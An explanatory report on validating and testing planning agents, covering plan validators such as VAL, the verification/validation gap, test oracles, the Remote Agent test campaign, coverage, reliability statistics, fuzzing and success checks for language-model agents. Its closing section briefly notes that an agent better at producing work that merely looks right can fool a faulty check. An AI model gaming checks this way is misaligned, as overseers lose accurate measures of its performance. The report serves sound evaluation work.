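# Validating discrete planning agents: what testing and formal verification can and cannot show

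## Planning agents and what it means to validate one

A discrete planning agent reaches a goal by choosing actions one after another, each of which takes the world directly from one distinct state to the next. Problems in which a quantity changes smoothly, such as a battery's charge, are not discrete. Space agencies have commissioned discrete planning agents to schedule months of observations and radio contacts for a spacecraft. Language-model agents that work through websites, operating systems and code also proceed one action at a time.

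Validating such an agent means establishing that it does what people need in the environment where it will operate. Most available tools only compare the agent's behaviour with a written description of the world and the goal, so a favourable result is no more reliable than that description.

### The planning task

The simplest form of the problem, which researchers call classical planning, assumes that every action has exactly one outcome and that the agent can know the full state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write a planning task of this kind as Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩:

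- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions, with every name filled in, so that moving from room A to room B is one action and moving from B to C is another.
- γ is the transition function. γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. Where γ(s, a) has no value, the agent cannot take a in s.
- s₀ is the initial state.
- G is the set of goal states, a subset of S.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. Each action produces a new state, s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t), starting from s₀. The plan is executable if γ has a value at every step. It is valid if it is executable and the last state, s_T, belongs to G.

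A domain model describes γ compactly, since listing it in full is impractical for all but small problems. The model gives each kind of action its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. Domain models are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A state in PDDL is the set of facts that hold in it. Taking an action in state s deletes the facts in the set del and then adds those in the set add, so the new state is (s \ del) ∪ add.

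### The delivery robot and the fire door

Four rooms, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, with a fire door between B and C. A robot delivers three parcels and can carry one at a time. Its domain model has five kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a neighbouring room | The robot is in the first room; between B and C, the door is open | The robot is in the second room |
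| Pick up a parcel | The robot and the parcel are in the same room; the robot carries nothing | The robot carries the parcel |
| Put down a parcel | The robot carries the parcel | The parcel is in the robot's room; the robot carries nothing |
| Open the door | The robot is in B or C; the door is closed | The door is open |
| Close the door | The robot is in B or C; the door is open | The door is closed |

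With the names filled in, these become 32 actions: six moves, twelve pick-ups, twelve put-downs and two for the door.

There are 896 states, and the robot can get from any of them to any other. If the robot carries nothing, each of the three parcels lies in one of four rooms, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements. If it carries a parcel, there are three choices of parcel and 4 × 4 places for the other two, which gives 48. Multiplying the total of 112 parcel arrangements by four robot positions and two door positions gives 896.

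Suppose the robot and all three parcels start in A with the door closed, and the goal is that parcel 1 is in D. The goal specifies only that one fact, so 192 of the 896 states satisfy it, half of them with the door open. The shortest plan, which leaves the door open, has six actions: pick up parcel 1, move to B, open the door, move to C, move to D, put down parcel 1. No shorter plan works, because the robot needs three moves to reach D and must also pick up the parcel, open the door and put the parcel down.

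### Planners, policies and language-model agents

Three kinds of system might drive this robot. One is a planner, a program that takes the domain model, the initial state and the goal, searches for a plan and returns the whole plan. An engineer can then inspect all six actions before the robot moves.

A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that picks the next action from the current state. For one fixed goal, a deterministic policy for the robot is equivalent to a table with an action for each of the 896 states. A plan appears only when the policy runs, as the sequence of actions the robot takes. The six-action delivery uses six entries of the table, so it doesn't test the other 890.

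A language-model agent acts through tool calls, structured requests that the surrounding software carries out. Some calls only inspect the state ("epistemic" calls) and others change it ("ontic" calls). Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues model the agent as a policy over its interaction history, meaning every call it has made and every observation it has received. Two runs can therefore reach the same one of the 896 states by different routes and then continue differently, so a table of 896 entries, one per state, cannot describe such an agent.

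A language model can do worse at acting step by step than at writing complete plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues posed 50 tasks in ordinary language, 40 of them solvable, and kept a hidden PDDL model of each for checking. Language models had either to write out a complete plan or to act step by step through tools, where one inapplicable action ended the run. The best configuration for writing plans solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks. The best one for acting solved 16, and it used the same underlying model, GPT-4o. The paper proves that an agent could always have fetched the task description, worked out a full plan and then carried it out, so the environment did not force this loss. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. These are old models, chosen because they lack built-in long reasoning, and each configuration ran once, so the figures are weak evidence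 about the agents of late 2026. They do give a reason not to assume that a verdict on a model's written plans also holds for an agent built on that model.

### How a validator checks a plan

A plan validator is a program that decides whether a candidate plan is valid for a given planning task. The best-known one is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) write in *VAL* that they first built the tool for the Third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL takes a domain file with the actions, a problem file with the initial state and goal, and one or more plans, according to its download page, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

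VAL does no searching here. It simulates the plan from the initial state, as follows for the six-action delivery.

1. Pick up parcel 1. The robot and the parcel are both in A and the robot carries nothing, so the preconditions hold. VAL deletes the facts that parcel 1 is in A and that the robot is empty-handed, and adds the fact that the robot carries parcel 1.
2. Move to B. The robot is in A, and no door stands between A and B. The robot is now in B.
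3. Open the door. The robot is in B and the door is closed. The door is now open.
4. Move to C. The robot is in B and the door is open, which it would not have been without step 3. The robot is now in C.
5. Move to D. The robot is in C. It is now in D.
6. Put down parcel 1. The robot carries it. Parcel 1 is now in D.

VAL then compares the goal with this last state, finds parcel 1 in D, and accepts the plan.

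Without step 3, the check fails at the next move because the door is closed. In verbose mode, VAL identifies the failed action and advises that the door would have to be open. The advice does not include how to meet that condition, but Howey and colleagues also describe automatic repair for cases like this one, where only one action could supply the missing condition.

A plan can be executable and still not reach the goal. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite directly for plans, 45% of its plans for the solvable tasks were executable, but only 25% reached the goal. Across all the models and prompting strategies, the more common failure was an action whose preconditions did not hold.

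The usual argument for trusting a validator more than a planner is that checking a plan takes much simpler software than finding one, so people can inspect the validator more easily and it is less likely to contain mistakes. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) set out this argument in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, but add that it weakens as the planning language grows. In their example of two lifts, actions take time and a lift's door must stay closed throughout a move, so the validator must also check conditions between the start and end of an action. Some PDDL constructs can also be interpreted in more than one way, and which plans are correct depends on the interpretation.

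Even for classical planning, the checker can be wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL could confuse two distinct facts. Given objects named O, OA, OB and AOB, it treated a fact about O and AOB as identical to the corresponding fact about OA and OB, because both pairs spell OAOB when run together. They used this fault to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. It had not shown up on the competition's benchmark problems.

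To fix this, they defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, and proved that their own validator accepts a plan exactly when the task is well-formed and the plan meets the definition. The definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL's C++ code, so a person can realistically read it. The theorem does not cover the code that reads in the files, so users still have to trust that code without proof.

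### A valid plan that the manager rejects

The six-action plan leaves a fire door open. The building's manager needs that door shut and would reject the plan. But VAL made no error in accepting it, and Abdulaziz and Lammich's formally verified checker would accept it too.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, define verification as checking that a system meets its specified requirements ("building the system right"), and validation as checking that the models accurately represent the knowledge and objectives of the people behind them ("building the right system"). The six-action plan passes verification against the domain model and the goal, but it fails validation because the goal does not express what the manager wants. Planning researchers call VAL's job "plan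 validation", although engineers would call it verification.

A planner's domain description can omit a requirement that its plans must meet. MrSPOCK, the planner that Cesta and colleagues worked on, drafts three-month plans for Mars Express, the European Space Agency's Mars orbiter. The orbiter's maintenance windows must be between two and five orbits apart, but the developers put that rule in the search procedure instead of the domain description. A check against the domain description alone would accept a plan with badly spaced maintenance.

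*Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) defines this gap in terms of accuracy and completeness. A domain model is accurate if what it asserts is true of the application as the requirements describe it. It is complete for a given problem if every plan that solves the problem in the model is acceptable under the requirements, and every acceptable solution corresponds to a plan in the model. Even if every row of the robot's table of actions is accurate, the model is incomplete for the delivery task because it allows a plan that is unacceptable under the requirements. McCluskey and colleagues concede that when the requirements are only informal, as the manager's are, checking accuracy is essentially an informal process too.

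They also observe that developers often use a weaker standard, calling a model validated once a planner produces an acceptable plan from it. The robot has an acceptable seven-action plan, in which it closes the door behind it from room C before going on to D. If a planner returned this plan, the manager would be satisfied, but the model would still allow the six-action plan.

### What a verdict depends on

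In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and trace the term to William Howden in 1978. Formally, it is a partial function from sequences of inputs and observations to true or false, so it may give no answer for some runs. They judge an oracle against the ground truth, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. If the manager's judgement is the ground truth, VAL plus the delivery goal is an unsound oracle because it accepts the six-action plan.

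Barr and colleagues acknowledge that the ground truth is unavailable in all but trivial cases. When no adequate automatic oracle exists, the last source of information is a person who knows the unwritten expectations. One can treat that person's verdict as correct by definition, but correctness then becomes subjective.

Any claim that the delivery robot works depends first on which cases were tried. If we count only goals of the form "this parcel in this room", there are 12 goals, each unmet in 704 starting states, which gives 8,448 tasks. The six-action plan solves 16 of them, because the robot must start empty-handed in room A with parcel 1 there and the door closed, while parcels 2 and 3 can each be in any of the four rooms. Larger systems have too many cases to try them all. The engineers who tested the planner of NASA's Remote Agent, an experiment in spacecraft autonomy, met this problem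 early on.

The claim also depends on the success check, particularly on how much of a run it observes. Many benchmarks for language-model agents check only the end state, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that passing such a check does not certify the actions that led there. For example, a robot that forced the fire door on the way would still pass a check that looks only at whether parcel 1 is in D.

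Checking every action requires a domain model that defines which actions were possible, and that model may be wrong about the building. For example, the real door might swing shut by itself, while in the model it stays open. The goal, "Parcel 1 is in D", contains no condition on the door, so neither more test cases nor a better simulation of the building would make the six-action plan fail.

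## Test suites: choosing the cases and what passing them shows

The three-parcel robot has 8,448 single-parcel tasks, few enough for a computer to try every one. With ten parcels, there are too many to try them all. The same counting method gives 4¹⁰ + 10 × 4⁹ = 3,670,016 parcel arrangements and 29,360,128 states. There are 40 goals of the form "this parcel in this room", each unmet in 22,544,384 states, which makes about 902 million tasks. At one task a second, trying each of them once would take more than 28 years.

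Testers run only a small selection of the possible cases. How they choose those cases determines which faults they can find, and whether finding none supports any conclusion about the cases they left out.

### All values and all pairs

Testers often describe each input as a list of parameters with a few possible values each. When the ten-parcel robot starts empty-handed, its starting state has twelve parameters. Eleven give the rooms of the robot and the parcels, with four possible values each, and the twelfth gives the state of the door, with two. Together they allow 8,388,608 combinations.

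An all-values suite starts from a baseline case that is known to work and changes one parameter at a time until every value has appeared. If parameter i has vᵢ values, the suite needs 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases, which for the robot is 1 + 11 × 3 + 1 = 35. When a case fails, the tester knows which change to suspect.

An all-pairs suite includes every combination of values for every two parameters in at least one case. The robot has 968 such combinations, but a single case covers 66 of them, one for each pair of parameters. All-pairs suites therefore grow slowly as parameters are added. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) gives the number of cases as proportional to (v/2) log₂ k for k parameters with v values each, so doubling the number of parameters adds a fixed number of cases.

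All-pairs testing can miss a fault that appears only when three parameters have particular values. Suppose the robot can open the door from B or C, but the engineer who wrote its domain model left out C. The goal is for parcel 1 to be in C, and the tester varies three parameters with two values each.

| Case | Robot starts in | Door | Parcel 1 starts in | Door action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
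| 1 | A | Open | D | None |
| 2 | A | Closed | B | Open from B |
| 3 | C | Open | B | None |
| 4 | C | Closed | D | None |

These four cases cover every pair of values, and the planner solves all of them. The fault shows only when the robot starts in C, the door is closed and the parcel is in B, because only then must the robot open the door from C. The planner would then wrongly report that no plan exists. The other four combinations also cover every pair and would have caught the fault, so whether the tester finds it depends on which of the two suites the test generator produces.

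### The Remote Agent planner tests

Smith, Feather and Muscettola used both methods on the planner of the Remote Agent. The Remote Agent ran on the Deep Space 1 probe and was the first AI agent to control a NASA spacecraft. Its planner scheduled the probe's ion engine, camera and turns. Nobody would look at a plan before the spacecraft began to carry it out. The tests had to show that the planner would find a plan within its time limit, which the team called converging, and that the plan would be correct.

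The team described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the length of a turn. Several had infinite or very large ranges. A test engineer picked a few values that seemed likely to lie at important boundaries. When the engineer had no strong intuition about where those were, they picked a high, a middle and a low value. For the goals, the team varied the two mission profiles it expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days.

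Failures in the all-pairs cases were hard to diagnose because each case differed from the baseline in several ways at once, so the team added an all-values set. When an all-pairs case failed, the analyst first assumed that the failure had the same cause as that of a failed all-values case with a parameter value in common, and looked further only if the case still failed after the fix.

The suite had 289 cases, and Smith and colleagues put the work of one test cycle at 5.6 work-weeks. Running the cases and the automatic checks took only 0.1 of a week, so a faster computer would have made almost no difference to how many cases the team could handle. Updating and debugging the cases and tools took three weeks, mostly because the domain model, the mission profiles and the interfaces kept changing. Reviewing the output took a week and a half, and filing and closing bug reports took one week.

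A plan can obey the planner's domain model and still be wrong, because the model itself may be wrong. The testers therefore used an automatic checker to test each plan against both the model and a second, smaller specification. They wrote this specification in first-order predicate logic (a formal language for statements such as "for every engine burn there is a later idle period") and had spacecraft engineers review an English version. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes how the checker loaded a plan into a database and ran the constraints as queries, after automatically translating more than 200 of them from the planner's language. Checking plans against the model showed whether the planner obeyed it, and checking them against the reviewed specification gave some evidence about the model itself.

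The checker also helped with a problem peculiar to planning languages: modellers sometimes had to split one simple requirement into several constraints that the planner could accept. The database language was more flexible, so Smith could write the original requirement as a single query and check that the split version had the intended effect. For the delivery robot, a second specification, written by someone who had not written the goal, might include the rule that the fire door is shut at the end, and so reject the six-action plan. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a second specification can also be incomplete, and that its English version can be mistranslated.

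The team recorded which tests exposed which bugs.

| Kind of bug | Found by all-values cases | Found only by all-pairs cases | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The last column covers a small set of interface tests and bugs found during development. The two systematic suites caught 88% of the bugs in the first two rows but only about half of the rest. The table omits bugs that every method missed, so these figures probably overstate the share of all bugs that the suites catch. Testing pairs of values mattered most for failures to find a plan in time. Smith and colleagues suggest that such failures often come from several constraints interacting, which a single unusual value is less likely to trigger.

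One bug in the last column had the same form as the robot's faulty door. It depended on the time the ion engine needed to start, the time until the next navigation window and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid. All-pairs testing did not find it, and the team discovered it by luck while integrating the software. A tester who had derived the equation relating these three quantities from the domain model could have written a test case for the boundary.

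After the final baseline was fixed, the team did something similar for start times. It worked out by hand 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and wrote 88 cases at, near and between them. These cases exposed two new bugs. The team also used them to estimate that the planner would fail to find a plan at only 0.5% of possible start times, a far more specific conclusion than the main suite could support.

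Testing only variations on two expected profiles nearly went wrong when, for operational reasons, the mission had to change its profile radically at the last minute. The profile shrank from six days to two, with five goals deleted and others moved. Smith and colleagues write in one passage that the new profiles exposed no new bugs, which was fortunate because there would have been little time to fix any, but in another that the compressed schedule removed the slack between activities and caused new failures to find a plan. Either way, the earlier cases had given little evidence about the profile the mission flew.

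The team could have tested a much wider range of goals with a manageable number of cases. It calculated that 140 parameters could describe any profile with up to three goals of each type, and that an all-pairs suite with three values per parameter would need only 175 cases. But many of those cases would contain impossible combinations of goals, and someone would have to distinguish the resulting failures from real ones. There would also be no assurance that testing pairs of values was enough.

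The planner showed no faults in flight (the deadlock that occurred was in another component). But Smith and colleagues write that they "still have no objective measure of the delivered reliability". They could not calculate how likely the planner was to fail on its next input, or even how much of its possible behaviour they had tested.

### Coverage

A coverage measure divides a system's possible behaviour into classes and counts how many a test suite has exercised. Ordinary software has many such measures, such as the share of program lines run. Smith and colleagues knew of none for planners and called for some. One of their proposals was to count the constraints in the domain model that a plan uses, and to require a suite to exercise each constraint in every way it can apply.

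Measured coverage depends heavily on the choice of classes. The robot's six-action plan uses four of the five kinds of action, since it never closes the door. It uses six of the 32 actions with names filled in. The three-parcel model has 2,336 transitions, counting every action in every state where the robot can take it, and the plan uses six of them. A tester could therefore report the same run as 80%, 19% or 0.3% coverage. The seven-action plan that closes the door behind the robot covers all five kinds of action by itself.

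Tests that cover every transition do not necessarily cover every order in which transitions can occur. That matters for agents whose behaviour depends on their history. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how fast the number of histories grows for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which work from a library of recipes written in advance. The BDI literature calls these recipes plans, but they can contain subgoals as well as actions. An agent that wants to get home might have recipes for taking the train, cycling and taking the bus. If the trains are delayed, the agent tries another recipe that suits the situation.

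They counted paths, meaning the sequences of successful and failed actions that a run can produce. Their smallest example has three levels of goals and 62 actions. Each goal has two recipes, and each recipe above the bottom level has two subgoals. Without retries, a bottom-level goal can succeed in two ways, one for each recipe, a middle-level goal in 2 × 2² = 8 ways, and the top goal in 2 × 8² = 128.

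If the agent tries the other recipe when one fails, a bottom goal can succeed in four ways, because either recipe may work at once or after the other has failed. A middle goal can then succeed in 1,024 ways. The top goal can succeed in about 6.33 × 10¹² ways and fail in another 1.82 × 10¹³. Of their four examples, the one with the most paths has 627 actions and more than 10¹⁸⁴ ways to succeed.

The retries that cause this growth make the agent much harder to test exhaustively, but they also make it much less likely to fail. In another of Winikoff and Cranefield's calculations, a three-level agent has three recipes per goal, three subgoals per recipe and a 5% chance that each action fails. Its top goal fails 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% of the time with them.

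Winikoff and Cranefield infer that testing cannot cover whole programs of this kind. They count paths because an action may work differently after a failed attempt has changed the world. Their count treats all paths alike, though many require an unlikely series of failures. In a smaller two-level example, only 426 of 2,946 paths contain two or fewer failed actions. They also assume that the trees are perfectly regular, an assumption they call clearly unrealistic.

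Far fewer tests are needed for all-edges coverage, a less demanding standard that requires tests to follow every branch of the program at least once. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) finds that the 62-action agent needs 141 tests and the 627-action agent 10,777, which is feasible. An ordinary program of 62 statements, with a realistic number of exception handlers, needs at most 122, so the smallest agent is only slightly harder to test. In one of the four examples, the agent needs fewer tests than the worst ordinary program of its size. Winikoff stresses, however, that software testers regard all-edges coverage as a minimum, and that there are reasons to prefer all-paths coverage for agents affected by their history.

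Under the softer result, the claim that systematic testing is hopeless no longer holds. But 141 passing tests are still not equivalent to checking 6.33 × 10¹² paths, because they show only that each branch worked once, after one particular history.

### How many clean runs bound a failure rate

A tester who wants to estimate a failure rate can use statistics instead of coverage. Suppose the runs are independent and resemble real use, and each fails with probability p. The probability that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long series of successes is unlikely if p is large, so it is evidence that p is small.

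For 95% confidence, we look for the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

An agent with a true failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of completing n runs without failing. By this rule, showing that the robot fails in at most one delivery in 10,000 takes about 30,000 deliveries without a failure. A simulator that takes one second per delivery would finish in a little over eight hours, but the result would apply only to the simulated building. In the real building, at five minutes per delivery, the same test would take 104 days of continuous running. A count of zero failures also means little unless the success check catches every failure.

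This bound does not hold for hand-picked cases. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that test cases must be selected in the way that real use produces them, because a program's reliability depends on its environment and can differ greatly from one user to another. The model in which the robot cannot open the door from C fails in one of the eight combinations of robot position, door and parcel. Suppose the same suite is used to test this model for two buildings. In the first, that combination turns up once in a thousand deliveries, and the fault is a rare nuisance. In the second, the robot spends its nights in C behind a closed door and most morning parcels arrive in B, so most morning deliveries will fail.

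Even if the Remote Agent had passed all 289 test cases, that would not have shown a failure rate below 3/289, or about 1%, because the cases did not reproduce the frequencies of real use. The team had chosen values at suspected boundaries and arranged them to cover pairs of values, which is a sensible way to find bugs.

Repeating cases also breaks independence. A deterministic planner that solves a task once will solve it every time, so 30,000 repetitions show no more than one run. Language-model agents can behave differently on each attempt, so repeating a task gives more information about that task. But 30,000 runs spread over the same 50 tasks would bound the failure rate only for those 50.

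Repairing a fault may introduce a worse one, and runs from before the repair provide no evidence about the new fault. Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free runs since the last fix. Suppose the robot fails on its 20,000th delivery, an engineer repairs the program, and 10,000 clean deliveries follow. Only those 10,000 runs count, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about three in 10,000. Rerunning the old suite is a useful check that the repair worked, but developers have altered the program until it passes that suite, so those cases are no longer a fair sample.

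Some statistical models use the record of earlier failures and fixes, fitting a trend and extrapolating it. Littlewood's data show why this helps less than one might hope. A command and control system had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds of testing. Nearly twelve times as much testing had raised the estimate less than fourfold. Testing finds frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. In records from large IBM systems that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

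### Very low failure rates

Testing alone cannot show that a system on which lives depend is reliable enough, because the required failure rates are too low to measure in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so the expected wait for a single failure when testing one copy is 1,141,550 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

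Extrapolating from earlier fixes doesn't make the method workable. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

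Butler and Finelli's argument depends on how often a system receives new input. The program in their calculation handles ten inputs a second, so its probability of failure on each input can be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that receives one input a day can have a much higher probability of failure per input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure drops to 1.32 years, and for one input a month it is 16 days. Some planners receive input this rarely, since a spacecraft may need a new plan only every few days. But Butler and Finelli point out that such systems usually take longer to process each input too. The Remote Agent's planner, for example, typically had between one and four hours to produce a plan.

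The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. A delivery robot's reliability requirement is likely to be modest enough for statistical testing to be worthwhile. But anyone who claims that a planning agent has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure needs evidence besides a record of passed tests.

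### Searching for failures with guided fuzzing

Fuzzing uses the test budget to find failures rather than to estimate a failure rate. A fuzzer generates inputs at random, alters them slightly and keeps the altered inputs that look promising. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes fuzzing alongside other techniques for testing learned policies, including genetic algorithms, which recombine promising test cases, and metamorphic testing, which checks that a change such as different weather does not alter a decision it should not affect. Researchers have since built fuzzing into methods that use a planner to judge a policy.

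Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), in *MDPFuzz*, presented a fuzzer for policies that act in Markov decision processes. These are environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with an element of chance, and in which each action earns a numerical reward. Their tool needs no access to the inside of the policy. It works in a loop:

1. Choose a starting state from a pool. The tool prefers states where a small change has a large effect on the total reward.
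2. Alter that state slightly and check that it is still realistic and that a good policy could avoid a crash from it.
3. Run the policy and record the sequence of states.
4. If the run ends in a crash, such as a collision, save the starting state as a failure.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool if the run earned less reward than the run it came from, or if the sequence of states was unlike earlier ones.

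The last condition is a form of coverage. The tool fits a probability distribution to earlier sequences and counts a sequence as new if its density under that distribution falls below a threshold. Altering only the starting state keeps every run coherent, since a driving scene whose cars suddenly change position partway through would reveal nothing about real driving.

In 12 hours the tool found an average of 162 crashes in a driving policy and 136 in a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance, where it tried about 161,500 altered starting states. Dividing 136 by 161,500 does not give the network's failure rate, because the search is directed toward crashes. Pang and colleagues also retrained the aircraft network on the failures, and a new 12-hour search then found 29 crashes, compared with 139 before retraining. They reported that the freshness condition made the tool more effective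 but acknowledged that the tool cannot find every input that leads to a crash.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, contradict the claim about freshness and report severe bugs in the original code. In one test problem, the pool stored references to starting states instead of copies. These states changed as the policy ran, so the fuzzer altered the final states of earlier runs instead of their starting states. For most problems, the code also lacked the fuzzer without freshness that the original study had used for comparison.

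The replication team rewrote the tool from the published description and compared it with the same fuzzer without freshness and with purely random testing on seven problems, with 5,000 tests each. The fuzzer without freshness always found at least as many failures as the full tool, and 175% more on the aircraft problem. Calculating freshness also more than doubled the running time on every problem except the driving one. The team tried other settings for the freshness calculation and found none that justified using it.

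Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven problems. One of these was a discrete planning problem much like the delivery robot's, in which a taxi on an 18-by-13 grid picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. A failure was a collision or an invalid action, such as trying to drop off a passenger when the taxi was empty. These results are good evidence that altering promising cases finds more failures than drawing new ones at random, at least when failures are fairly common.

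The exception was a simulated Moon landing, where all three methods did equally well. It was by far the hardest problem for the testers because the policy failed from only about 0.5% of starting states. Mazouni and Gotlieb report a further test with four million evenly spaced starting states, to see whether the failures were scattered with no pattern for a fuzzer to follow. The failures clustered in certain regions, but the fuzzers still gained no advantage. At a failure rate of 0.5%, random testing finds about 25 failures in 5,000 runs. At a rate of one in 10,000, which would take 30,000 deliveries without a failure to establish, 5,000 runs would probably find none.

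## Deciding whether a run succeeded when success is informal

Mazouni and Gotlieb could define a failure exactly for their taxi, but most requests to an agent are vaguer. Suppose a language-model agent controls the delivery robot, and the building's manager tells the agent to "deliver parcel 1 to room D properly". Before anyone can score a run, someone has to decide what "properly" requires and which record of the run to check.

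### From a request to a check

The simplest check is a script that inspects the final state and passes the run if parcel 1 is in D. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) includes advice on writing such scripts in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of requirements for tests of AI agents. The script should accept every final state that a successful run could produce. If it requires an exact match with a reference run that ended with the robot in D, it will wrongly fail a robot that delivers the parcel and returns to A. It should also check things that the agent had no reason to change, such as the positions of parcels 2 and 3. The required state should be complex enough that a trivial change cannot produce it by luck.

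When the agent's product is code, testers usually run hidden unit tests, small programs that the agent cannot see. If the manager asks the agent to repair the domain model in which the robot cannot open the door from C, the tests might run a planner on the repaired model for a few deliveries. Testers can also check every action against a domain model, as VAL does, ask a person to review the run, or ask a second language model to judge a transcript of it.

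| Check | What it reads | What it ignores | How it passes bad work | How it fails good work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state script | The final state | How the agent got there | The robot forced the door on the way | The script's author did not foresee a correct final state |
| Hidden unit tests | What the agent's code does on chosen inputs | Other inputs, and how readable the code is | The repair works only for the tested deliveries | The tests expect a function name that the request never mentioned |
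| Check on every action | Each action and the resulting state, according to a domain model | Whatever the model and goal omit | The goal has no condition on the door | The model lacks an action that the real robot can take |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer looks at | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | The reviewer misses a bug | The reviewer dislikes the style |
| Language-model judge | Usually a transcript or a final answer | Events that the transcript omits | The judge accepts an empty or a confident wrong answer | The judge misreads an unusual correct answer |

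### Acceptance criteria

Software teams often write down informal wishes as user stories, such as "As the building manager, I want the robot to shut the fire door behind it, so that a fire cannot spread". Each story comes with acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the user will accept the system's behaviour. In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (2022), Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues turn these criteria into automatic checks on an agent's log.

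In each criterion, "Given" states the preconditions, "When" states the trigger and "Then" states the required result, using "immediately", "eventually", "always" or "never". A criterion for the robot could be "Given that the agent is a delivery robot, when it believes that the fire door is open, then eventually it believes that the door is closed." The software reconstructs the agent's beliefs at every time step from the log, stores them in a database and turns each criterion into queries, much as the Remote Agent's testers did with their logical requirements.

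The six-action plan fails this criterion and the seven-action plan meets it. If the manager had written "immediately", the seven-action plan would also fail, because the robot has to go through the door before closing it.

The software distinguishes three reasons for an unmet criterion: the trigger never occurred, it occurred when the preconditions were false, or it occurred when they were true but the required result did not follow. Only the third is direct evidence of wrong behaviour. If every test delivery runs from A to B, the robot never opens the door, and the tester learns that the suite did not test the rule. A report with only passes and fails could easily count those deliveries as passes.

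Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on a simulation that emergency services were trialling as a planning aid. It modelled how Australian residents behave during bushfires, and one criterion required residents with dependents to eventually head towards those dependents. The method found requirements that the simulation did not meet. But the experts who supplied the stories had an incomplete view of the behaviour they wanted, and the developers often had to add more stories. The criteria also refer to what the agent believes, which suits a simulation of human decisions. However, a robot with a faulty sensor could believe that an open door is closed, and so pass a criterion that requires it to be closed.

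### Correcting for a faulty check

A false pass is a bad run that the check accepts, and a false fail is a good run that it rejects. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of bad runs that pass and b the share of good runs that fail. The observed pass rate q is then

q = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

The first term counts good runs that pass and the second counts bad runs that pass. Solving for s gives

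s = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose the robot passes 40% of its runs, with a = 15% and b = 5%. Its true success rate is 0.25/0.80, or about 31%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 313 are good, and 297 of those pass. Of the 687 bad runs, 103 pass. So 103 of the 400 passes are false, which is about 26%, although only 15% of bad runs pass. Some published audits report the share of bad runs that pass, and others report the share of passes that are bad.

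If a and b are the same for both agents, the faulty check still ranks them correctly and only shrinks the gap between them, here to 80% of its true size. If one agent is better at producing work that looks right, its value of a is higher and the ranking can reverse.

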